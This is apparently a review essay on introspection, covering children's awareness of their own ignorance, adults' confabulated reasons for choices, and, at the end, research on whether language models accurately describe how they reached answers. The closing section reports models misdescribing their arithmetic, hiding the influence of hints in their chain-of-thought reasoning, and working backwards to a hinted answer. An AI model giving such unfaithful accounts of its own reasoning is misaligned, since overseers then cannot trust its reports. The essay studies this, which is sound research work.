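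At all three ages, children chose the doubtful face more often after picking the wrong drawing. In another part of the experiment they could decline to pick, and they tended to decline on the items they had doubted when they had to choose. Children who were better at judging their certainty also avoided more mistakes, even after Lyons and Ghetti allowed for differences in self-restraint.

These children reported accurately on their own minds, but they may have used clues that anyone could see. Lyons and Ghetti (2011), in *The Development of Uncertainty Monitoring in Early Childhood*, found that 3-year-olds seemed to judge their certainty mainly by how long they took to answer, while older preschoolers did not. An adult with a stopwatch could judge a 3-year-old's certainty the same way. To test whether older children can judge their own certainty better than an observer can, researchers could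 show adults silent films of the children choosing answers and ask the adults to pick the faces that match how certain the children were.

At 3, the ability also seems to depend on the task. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Can Reflect on What They Don't Know* describes an experiment in which 81 children saw a series of drawings, then had to say which of two drawings they had seen before. Only the 4- and 5-year-olds were less confident when they were wrong. Three-year-olds can see when a drawing is hard to make out, but they have no such visible cue when their memory of it is weak.

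### Saying "I don't know"

Harris, Bartz and Rowe report in *Young children communicate their ignorance and ask questions* that toddlers also communicate ignorance in everyday life by looking towards an adult, shrugging and, increasingly, saying "I don't know".

In *'I Don't Know'*, Harris, Yang and Cui (2017) studied how children used the verb "know" in conversation up to the age of 3. The children said "I don't know" more often than "You don't know", but they asked whether someone else knew something more often than whether they themselves did. Sobel suggests that children may be aware of their own ignorance before they are aware of other people's.

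The study covered three children, two who spoke English and one who spoke Mandarin. We would expect the same pattern from adults. People say "I don't know" whenever they can't answer a question, but they rarely have a reason to tell someone "You don't know", and they almost never ask "Do I know?" The counts are therefore better evidence of what conversation requires than of whose ignorance is easier to notice. It would be more informative to know how often the children said "I don't know" about things they did know, which is hard to establish from recorded conversation but easy to test in an experiment with a toy and a box.

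### One toy out of two

Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape From Metaignorance*, hid toys in a box and asked 92 children, "Do you know now which toy is inside or do you not know?" In one condition the children saw no toys beforehand. In another they saw the toy in the box. In the partial-exposure condition they saw and named two toys before the experimenter hid one of them behind a screen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about whether they knew.

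| Age | Saw no toys | Saw two toys, but not which one went in | Saw the toy in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 97 | 22 | 88 |
| 4 | 84 | 31 | 97 |
| 5 | 80 | 35 | 100 |
| 6 | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

After seeing two toys, most children under 6 claimed to know which one was in the box. The youngest were not simply saying yes or trying to look clever, because when they had seen no toys, they almost always admitted that they did not know.

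Whenever a child claimed to know, the experimenter asked whether she really knew or was just guessing. Only 5 of the 45 children under 6 who heard this question ever admitted to guessing, compared with 21 of the 23 children aged 6 or 7. Those 23 were more than half of the older children, so most of the older group had also claimed to know at first. A child who admitted to guessing was scored as correct, so the sharp rise in scores at 6 comes partly from answers to the second question.

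Rohwer and colleagues think that young children mistake a plausible answer that comes easily for knowledge. If a child has just seen a pig and a train, "pig" comes to mind at once, but no answer does if she has seen no toys. Children might instead consider the odds but think a one-in-two chance is good enough. In a second experiment, 101 children saw 2, 3, 5 or 10 toys before the experimenter hid one. A guess would be wrong half the time with 2 toys and 90% of the time with 10, but the children were no more likely to admit ignorance when there were more toys.

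Young children judge another person's knowledge more accurately than their own when both are in the same position. In work by Pillow and colleagues that Rohwer and colleagues review, 5-year-olds rated their own guesses about a hidden ball as about 80% certain, but another person's guess in a similar task as 49% certain. A child who judged her own knowledge as she judges other people's, by asking what she had seen, would have been more accurate.

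### Why behaviour and words come apart

The trials on which Goupil's infants could not see the toy being hidden were also a kind of partial exposure. The infants knew that the toy was under one of two boxes and could easily have pointed to either. Yet they often asked for help, while most 4-year-olds in a similar position say they know.

Lack of vocabulary explains little of this difference, because the same 4-year-olds say "I don't know" when they have seen no toys. Rohwer and colleagues also tried a nonverbal version in pilot studies with 57 children aged 3 to 8. A cat or a dog went into an animal house unseen, and the child could leave a fish, a bone or both for it. Children won a star for leaving both and lost one for betting on a single animal. Children below school age tended to bet on one animal.

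Practice may matter more. The infants in Goupil's study had just learned that when they hadn't seen where the object was hidden, pointing did not work but looking at their parent did. In Rohwer's study, nothing went wrong for children who claimed to know when they did not.

Children may also be more careful when somebody else needs the answer. *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* (Kim, Paulus and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which 3- and 4-year-olds could decide whether to tell another person what was in a box. When the children had seen the possible objects but not which one was put in the box, they told the person less often than when they knew, and made more gestures of uncertainty. But when the experimenter asked the same children whether they knew, they tended to say yes.

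In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) used a conversation of this kind to ask children whether they knew something. Each child first saw three toy animals, one of which would be in a three-sided box. She then sat either at a clear window or at a side through which she could not identify the animal. A partner, who had to name the animal to win a sticker, asked her, "Do you know which animal it is?"

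Three-year-olds admitted ignorance on 81% of trials when a blurry window kept them from identifying the animal and, in a separate study, on 63% of trials when a solid wall did. They almost never did so when they could see the animal. About 90% of the correct admissions came in reply to the first question, so children were not just changing their answer because an adult repeated the question.

It is less clear that the partner made the difference. When the experimenter asked the question without a partner present, 3-year-olds still admitted ignorance on 45% of trials, compared with 22% in Rohwer's experiment. The difference between this 45% and the 63% with a partner was not statistically reliable. The box may have helped by making it obvious whether the child could see. Children had also learned in the warm-up for the partner game that it was acceptable not to know, which would help any child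 who was reluctant to admit ignorance.

Meyer and colleagues' results show that 3-year-olds can report partial ignorance in words, contrary to what Rohwer's figures suggest. But a child could have answered correctly without sensing any uncertainty, by checking which side of the box she was on, as anyone else in the room could have.

### Thinking about uncertainty or reacting to hesitation

When an infant looks to her parent for help, she may be thinking something like "I don't know where it is." Goupil and colleagues favour this sort of explanation, and argue that infants must be conscious of their uncertainty because they communicate it. But the infant might instead hesitate because neither box feels familiar, and have learned to look at her parent when that happens. Psychologists call this procedural metacognition, in which signals such as slowness or unfamiliarity can guide what a child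 does without her needing to think about her own knowledge.

Honeybees also avoid difficult choices, according to research that Goupil and colleagues cite. So unless bees think about their own knowledge, skipping a hard question is weak evidence that a toddler does.

Goupil and colleagues reply that their infants had little time to learn a habit, with at most two test trials at each level of difficulty, and that they did not ask for help more often as the test went on. They add that the untaught infants sometimes looked at their parents too, but no more often on hard trials. This suggests that infants don't automatically turn to a parent when they are stuck. But the taught infants may still have learned to do so during practice, when they were stuck twice and the parent helped both times.

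The two explanations make different predictions when a child doesn't hesitate despite not knowing the answer. This happens with partial exposure, because an answer comes to mind quickly even though the child has no grounds for it. A child who relies on hesitation will claim to know, while one who considers what she knows will not. Rohwer's results therefore suggest that most children under 6 rely on how easily an answer comes to mind, at least when nothing reminds them of what they have and haven't seen.

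Researchers could also test the opposite case, in which a child answers slowly but has good reason to be sure. They could make some easy drawings appear gradually on a screen, so that the child answers late but correctly. If she then points to the doubtful face, she is probably judging by how long she took to answer.

Reactions to uncertainty may come first and help children to recognise it later. UC Davis' *Insight Into Toddlers’ Awareness of Their Own Uncertainty* describes research in which 160 toddlers aged 25 to 32 months saw pairs of pictures, mostly covered by grey squares, and had to find one of them, such as the elephant. *How toddlers make decisions under uncertainty* reports that they slowed down and gathered more information when the situation was uncertain. The researchers suggest that children gradually learn to connect such signals with feelings, and then with words.

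Leckey, Gonzales and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with toddlers in *Toddlers' visual exploration during decisions predicts uncertainty monitoring 1 year later*. How toddlers looked at the pictures while deciding predicted how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones a year later. This fits the idea, but some children may simply be more careful than others at both ages.

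### Being unsure and knowing why

A child can judge accurately how sure she is of an answer without knowing how she reached it. If a 3-year-old points to the doubtful face because she answered slowly, she may not know whether she was slow because the drawing was unclear, she had forgotten the word or something had distracted her. A second grader who used Siegler's shortcut could be rightly certain that the answer was 18 and still say, wrongly, that she had added and subtracted.

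Rohwer and colleagues' experiment shows that young children can correctly say that they do not know something but often fail to explain why. When children who had seen none of the toys beforehand correctly said that they did not know which one was in the box, the experimenter asked them why. Children under 6 gave an acceptable reason, such as "You did not show me the toy!", 21% of the time, compared with 81% for the 6- and 7-year-olds. The scoring was strict, since "My mother has not told me that" counted as wrong although it may well have been true.

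Children had similar trouble explaining what they did know. After looking inside the box, nearly all of those under 5 correctly said that they knew which toy was in it, but they could explain how they knew in only 23% of cases, even though they had seen the toy about five seconds earlier.

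## Adults asked for the reasons behind a choice

Adults can easily say how they know what is in a box they have looked into, and they would not claim to have expected pencils in a Smarties tube. But they make mistakes similar to children's when a change of mind is more gradual or its cause is less obvious.

Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman that resembles the Smarties task. High-school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, students who agreed with one another about busing met in groups of three to discuss it. A fourth student, secretly working for the experimenters, argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it.

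Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers against the original forms. A control group remembered their opinions accurately. But the students who had started out in favour of busing on average recalled having opposed it.

The participants in the discussion had a week or two to forget, while the 3-year-olds had about ten seconds. They may have assumed that they had always held their current opinion, which is usually correct, since people seldom reverse an opinion in a single discussion. None of them said that the discussion had changed their position, so they missed both the change and its cause.

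### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by, under the guise of a consumer survey, which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the ones on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* gives the shares, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, or about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people.

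When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer". Nisbett and Wilson had been trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments, and had not planned to study position. They guess that shoppers look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen most of it.

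The denials may have been more accurate than they seem. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. Instead, 37 people chose one of the two pairs on the right, where 26 would be expected, so position need only have changed the choices of about 11 people. The other 41 could have been right to say that it had not affected them. But even on this low estimate, position influenced about 11 people, and none of them mentioned it.

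Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the knit, weave and sheerness of stockings seem like good reasons for liking them. But the four pairs were identical, so none of these could have made one pair better than another. Someone may still have thought that the last pair felt sheerer and chosen it for that reason. Her report would then be true, and would leave out only why that pair felt sheerer to her.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. The preference for the right may also be less general than this famous study suggests, since *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* mentions a replication with mixed results and several studies in which people favoured the middle.

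### A swinging cord

In the stocking study, the effect of position is visible only in the totals, so nobody can say which shoppers it influenced. Nisbett and Wilson's other main example, an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, comes closer to showing what influenced a particular person.

Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension lead, and each time Maier told them to do it a different way. Most could not find the solution he was waiting for, which was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other.

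When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords in motion as he wandered around the room. The person typically made a pendulum within 45 seconds. Maier immediately asked how the idea had come to them. One person answered, "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that even these people had observed its influence. They base this doubt on a decoy that Maier showed some participants before giving them the real hint. He twirled a weight on a cord, which he had established did not help anyone solve the problem. All of these participants said that the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not. A twirling weight looks more like the solution than a swaying cord does, so someone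 who was guessing would pick it.

The reports of participants who saw only the real hint are harder to interpret. Some may not have noticed the cord moving, or may have forgotten it once they had the answer. They would then have lacked a fact about the room, which is different from lacking access to their own thinking. The decoy group provides better evidence because its members considered the moving cord and still denied that it had helped.

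### Plausible causes

Nisbett and Wilson conclude from cases like these that people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgement or choice. When asked, people may judge how plausible it is that such a stimulus would have such an effect, rather than consult any memory of the process. They base this on ideas about cause and effect that they mostly share with the people around them. Their report is then correct only if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

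This does not mean that people are usually wrong about their reasons. If a stranger hits a man, the man will say he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, and he will be right. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real cause is plausible and easy to call to mind, and no other plausible cause is present. They also expect outside observers to give the same reports as the people themselves, whether or not those reports are correct, because both use the same ideas about causes.

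We should therefore expect people to also blame plausible things that had no effect. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 90 students rated a short documentary, and some watched it while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on the ratings, but 55% of the students who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first example of a category, such as detergents, that came to mind. The pairs were meant to prompt particular answers, in this case the brand Tide, and they raised the share of students who gave those answers from an average of 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said "Tide", students said that it was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. Almost none mentioned the words they had memorised,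 though nearly all could still recall them.

About half of the students who gave an intended answer would have given it anyway, so "My mother uses Tide" may often have been a complete explanation. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, which is not far from the half who had been influenced. But the students were wrong about which pairs had influenced them. For each intended answer, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The result ranged from 0, where nobody reported a real influence, to 244%, where more than twice as many students reported an influence as had been influenced.

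They then described the experiment to other people and asked how likely each pair was to produce its answer. The observers' estimates correlated with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' actual effects.

The errors in these studies are weak evidence of how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. They admit that they were bad at finding such situations. Most of the things they expected to influence people did not, and many that they expected to have no effect did, so their predictions were about as inaccurate as the participants' reports.

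### The applicant who spilled her coffee

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed an experiment to test both predictions at once. Female participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file said that she was physically attractive, whether it said that she had superb academic credentials, whether it said that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether it said that she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether participants expected to meet her.

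The participants rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. They then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers, who had not read the file, answered general questions instead, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

Nisbett and Bellows measured the actual effect of each factor by comparing the average rating with and without it. For each rating, this gave them five actual effects, five average reports from participants and five average predictions from observers. The table gives the correlations between these three sets. A correlation of 1 means that two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

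| Rating | Participants' reports compared with observers' predictions | Participants' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Good academic results are a well-known reason to think someone intelligent, and the participants were highly accurate on that rating. Observers who had never seen the file were at least as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Neither group was very accurate on the other ratings, but the two groups agreed closely with each other on all of the ratings.

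The agreement is the strongest part of the result because it is high on all four ratings. The evidence of inaccuracy is weaker than it looks because each correlation is based on only five pairs of numbers. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.11 from five pairs is compatible with a true value between about −0.85 and 0.9. Nisbett and Wilson call the participants' accuracy on these ratings "literally nil", but five factors are too few to establish that.

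### What the critics found in the same data

Smith and Miller objected in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that Nisbett and his colleagues had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies. They reanalysed the data from the job-application experiment and, contrary to Nisbett and Bellows, found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes.

An invented case shows why the choice of analysis could matter so much. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half of the readers like the applicant one point more, because it makes her seem human, and the other half like her one point less. Each reader knows exactly how the coffee affected her and reports it. The average effect and the average report are both zero. An observer who thinks coffee makes no difference also says zero, and looks just as accurate as the readers, although she knows nothing about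 any of them. The power saw could likewise have lowered some students' ratings and raised others'.

Averages can therefore hide accurate reports, but they are hard to avoid in this experiment. Each participant read only one version of the file, so nobody knows how someone who read about the spilled coffee would have judged the same woman without that detail.

Smith and Miller also argued that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that makes them impossible for anyone to know. Ericsson and Simon made the same objection to asking people to explain a difference between groups. This is a good objection to the conclusion that people lack access to their thinking, but a much weaker defence of their reports, because a shopper who answers "Why did you choose that pair?" still gives a reason with confidence, whether or not she can know it.

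Their other main complaint was that Nisbett and Wilson had made their position impossible to refute, since a wrong report of a cause would count as evidence of no access and a correct one as luck. This is only partly fair. The comparison with observers was meant to test the position, and participants could have proved more accurate than the observers. But Nisbett and Wilson were ready to attribute even that result to participants' private knowledge of their tastes and intentions.

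Philosophers still disagree about what the stockings study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have drawn the wrong lesson because they confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. On this view, the position of the stockings influenced a shopper's decision, but the decision itself consisted of steps such as comparing two pairs, hesitating and settling on one. Introspection could reveal those steps without revealing the influence of position. The article also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back on what has already happened.

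This is right about what the stocking study measured. Nobody asked the shoppers which pairs they had compared or when they had decided, and nobody filmed them to check, so they may have been able to report these things. However, people who ask for someone's reasons generally want to know what caused the choice, and the shoppers' answers did not help to explain that.

### Reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen

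The comparison between participants and observers eventually became unpopular. In a review of the first ten years of debate, the psychologist Peter White concluded that the original claim could not be tested and that tests of simpler versions had been inconclusive. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) quote him in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. They argue that part of the problem was that researchers could not say what a genuine report of a reason should look like, so they could not tell whether an ordinary one was confabulated.

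Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain a choice they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

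On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick. He had hidden a photograph of the other face behind each of the two on show, and he slid the hidden one across to the participant while his sleeve covered the original. She picked up the face she had just rejected and had to say why she preferred it.

People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time. The total was no more than 26% even when it included people who said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something. People with unlimited time to choose detected more swaps than people who had 2 or 5 seconds. It made no difference whether the two women looked alike.

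Fear of speaking up does not seem to explain these figures. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews confirmed that participants had missed the swaps and had not simply been afraid to mention them.

Many of the explanations were too general to tie to either face, since every face has a nose. Some could only have been about the wrong face, as when a person who had chosen a blonde woman said that they liked her dark hair. This is confabulation beyond reasonable doubt, and it is clearer than anything in the stocking study because the experimenters have evidence about this particular person and choice. Other explanations could only have been about the original face, as when a person said they chose the woman because she was smiling, while holding a picture of a solemn-looking woman. That person had remembered a real reason without noticing that it didn't fit the picture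 they now held.

Johansson and colleagues had independent raters score the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which choices had been swapped. The scores were the same for real and swapped choices. In the 2006 study, Johansson and colleagues tested 80 new participants, who missed the swaps about as often as before. One person who had been given the wrong face praised its "generous nose". The researchers encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, which raised the average length from 20 words to 97. They then used a computer to analyse the words and still found very few differences between explanations of real and swapped choices.

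The method also works with other senses. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked them to sample their choice again and explain why they had chosen it. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

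Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility, which they call a "radical reading", that people also confabulate about their real choices, since they explain these in much the same way as choices they did not make. The philosopher Peter Carruthers later drew on confabulation to argue that people interpret their own minds much as they interpret other people's.

A less radical reading is that explanations sound alike with and without a swap because everyone looks at the photograph in their hand and describes what is attractive about it. This would produce nonsense after a swap, but often the truth after an ordinary choice, because the face in their hand is the one that attracted them a few seconds earlier. On this reading, the experiment shows that people do not rely on a memory of choosing when they give their reasons, but it does not show that the reasons they normally give are false.

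The photograph also affects an adult's answer in some of the same ways that the pencils in the Smarties tube affect a child's. A 3-year-old is more likely to report her earlier belief correctly when the real contents are no longer there for her to name. For the same reason, an adult might report her reasons more accurately if she had to give them before anyone handed her a photograph.

A person who doesn't notice when the faces are swapped has lost track of which one she chose. Her false reasons follow from that mistake, so they are poor evidence about how well she could have explained her choice if she had remembered it.

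In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer guided the participants in describing how they had chosen. With this help, people detected the swaps much more often. So some information about how they chose is still available to them shortly afterwards, though ordinary questioning does not bring it out, and the usual failure does not reflect a fixed limit on what adults can know about their choices.

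The guidance may have helped people recall how they had decided, as Petitmengin and her colleagues believe. But talking about a choice also gives a person more time to memorize the chosen face, and that alone would help her spot the wrong one. She could detect a swap by remembering which face she chose, without knowing why she chose it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having another group spend the same amount of time describing only the face.

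### A hundred pairs of homes

Before 1977, psychologists had sometimes compared the weight people said they gave to different facts with the weight inferred from their decisions. Most of the participants were stockbrokers or clinical psychologists. The stated and inferred weights differed substantially but usually agreed to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged this partial agreement as almost the only evidence they could find that people could report such influences at all, and they attributed it to training. A stockbroker has learned how much weight to give a company's earnings, and he may be repeating that lesson when he describes his decisions. If so, he could describe another stockbroker's decisions equally well.

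Morris and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in their 2025 paper, with ordinary people and everyday choices. Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, using a table that listed nine attributes of each home, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In another study, participants chose between films and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

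The simplest model of such a choice multiplies the value of each attribute, *x*, by the weight that the person gives it, *w*, and adds up the results:

value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉.

The person picks the home with the higher weighted total. Suppose only size and kitchen matter. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 1. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen 0.2 values A at 0.76 and B at 0.52, so she picks A. With the weights reversed, she would value A at 0.34 and B at 0.88, and pick B. Researchers can learn little about her weights from one choice, but they can narrow them down from a hundred. Because each person makes so many choices, researchers can check her reports against her own behaviour, which Nisbett and Bellows could not do.

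After the last choice, participants said how much they had cared about each attribute. The correlation between each person's reported weights and the weights estimated from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, so they only had to name it. Excluding people who relied on one attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films.

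Experts had expected a lower correlation. Morris and colleagues described the task with the homes to 147 people in decision research, most of them academics, and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44, and the highest, made by three of them, was 0.80. The senior academics were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32.

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Morris and colleagues described three common shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute that matters, and asked participants whether they had used each one. Between 35% and 47% got all three right, well above the roughly 17% expected from random guessing, but more than half were wrong about at least one.

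Morris and colleagues paired participants with observers to find out whether the participants knew anything that an outsider could not have worked out. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and had to work out her weights and method. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. They did quite well with homes, where their average correlation works out at about 0.63, and worse with films, at about 0.32. The participants did better than the observers on both, and were also 24% to 35% more likely to describe the method correctly.

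These observers knew what people generally want in a home and had the same record of choices that the participant could have looked back on. This made them a much stronger comparison group than Nisbett and Bellows's observers, who had only a one-line description of each factor. So neither shared ideas about plausible causes nor inference from one's own behaviour can fully explain the participants' accuracy.

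The participants might still have been reporting tastes they already knew. Somebody who has always hated small homes could report a heavy weight on size without remembering any of the hundred choices. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of renting homes were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in traits such as age and background. But a person can know she hates small homes without having rented many. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a more direct check for such studies, asking for the weights before the choices as well as after. If the earlier answers predicted the choices as well as the later ones, the participants would not have needed to observe anything while choosing.

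The task also made it easier to report accurately. Participants saw the attributes in a table, had to wait 7 seconds before each choice, and had been instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. Many probably decided early on to go by size or location, and later remembered that decision.

None of the nine attributes was comparable to the position of a pair of stockings. Morris and colleagues randomised which home appeared on which side so that position would not distort the weights, but did not ask participants about it. A participant could have correctly reported that she cared twice as much about size as about the kitchen without knowing that she also tended to pick the home on the right.

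They propose an experiment combining the two kinds of influence. Subtle visual cues can change how much weight people give each attribute of their options, in ways that are hard to predict. If people who had seen such cues could say how their weighting had changed, they could not have worked it out from a plausible theory or from knowing their own tastes.

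## Language models asked how they got an answer

To check a person's report of how they reached a judgement, researchers usually have to infer the process from choices or response times. With a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, they can record and alter what happens inside. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Unlike with a child, researchers can also erase a conversation and run it again with one thing changed.

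### Carrying the one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes at the same time. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. The other finds only the last digit, which must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, the routes give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

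This method needs no carrying, because the rough route already uses both numbers in full. An estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to pick the right answer, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They also traced how the model computed the sum in the same conversation, and again found the two routes.

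The explanation is partly right, since the model did use the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But the researchers found no carrying in its calculation. Anyone who learned addition at school would have given the same explanation after seeing only the sum, so the reply is not evidence that the model has privileged access to its own reasoning. The model may also have treated "how did you get that?" as a request for the usual method, as some of Piaget's boys seem to have done. A better test would have been to describe both methods and ask the model which one it had used.

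Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic internally without such guidance. The second graders who used a shortcut but said they had added and subtracted made a similar mistake, although they were describing a method they had used on earlier sums.

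The tracing also has limits. A model's activations are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a stand-in with more interpretable parts, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Before corrections for the particular text under study, the best stand-in for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues say they got a satisfying account of about a quarter of the texts they tried, and that they published the successes.

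They therefore checked their findings by altering the original model. In one text, the model had to complete a date by adding 36 to 1959, and it gave 1995. When they replaced the part that handles "6 plus 9" with the part for "9 plus 9", the answer changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit route, but it doesn't show how often the model misdescribes its arithmetic.

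### Reasoning written before the answer

The model's description of carrying the 1 came after its answer. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before answering, which looks like a person thinking aloud. But a model uses the text it has already written as it continues, so the written reasoning may be part of the process that produces the answer, though not necessarily all of it.

Researchers can test whether a model reports what influenced its answer by adding a cue, such as a hint, to an exam question. If the answer changes, they check whether the model mentions the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, looked at multiple-choice questions on which a cue had influenced the model's answer. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers had trained to reason in writing, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a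 DeepSeek model without this training. The training seems to help a lot, but R1 still failed to describe the influence in about two cases out of five.

The answer a user sees can leave out more than the model's reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the final answer did not. In 11.8%, neither contained such words. These figures aren't comparable with Chua and Evans's, because a model can mention that a professor favours option B without acknowledging that this influenced its choice.

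A model's stated reasoning can be accurate even if it omits a hint that influenced it. In an example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a hint led a model to reinterpret "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. If the model reached its answer from that reading, its stated reasoning included a real step and left out only what had prompted it. The same would be true of a shopper who chose the last pair of stockings because it felt sheerer, but didn't mention that its position had made it feel that way.

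However, the written steps are sometimes invented. Anthropic researchers gave Claude a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, and found that it sometimes worked backwards, looking for intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. Piaget thought Weng had done this with his twos, but he had to guess, whereas the researchers could see the order of the steps inside the model. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, they found that the model had carried out the step its written reasoning described.

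### Putting a concept into the activations

In the Smarties task, the experimenter knows what the child believed because the experimenter created the belief. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did something similar with Claude models by adding a concept to their activations, a technique he calls concept injection.

To find the pattern for "bread", for example, he gave the model the text "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. He then subtracted its average activations for other words:

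*v* = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words.

The result, *v*, is a list of numbers that roughly represents bread. Later, while the model was responding to a text that did not mention bread, he added *v* to its activations *h* at the same layer:

new activations = *h* + *s* × *v*,

where *s* sets the strength. The text explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked the model whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

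Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria.

- Accuracy: the report has to be true.
- Grounding: the report has to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" only because its training taught it to.
- Internality: the model must not have worked out its state by reading its own earlier output.
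- Metacognitive representation: the model has to register the state as a state of its own before it reports it. If an injection simply makes the word "love" more likely, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then output "love" without having registered anything.

The injection tests grounding directly. For internality, Lindsey accepted a reply only if the model reported a thought before it mentioned the concept. In one reply that failed, the model denied detecting anything, used "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then changed its answer. He has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. A tendency to say "love" does not by itself make a model answer "yes" when asked whether there is an injected thought, so a model that answers "yes" has probably done something more.

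Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released models never reported detecting one, though a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the successes. Luck does not explain them either, since the model had to name the concept without a list to choose from.

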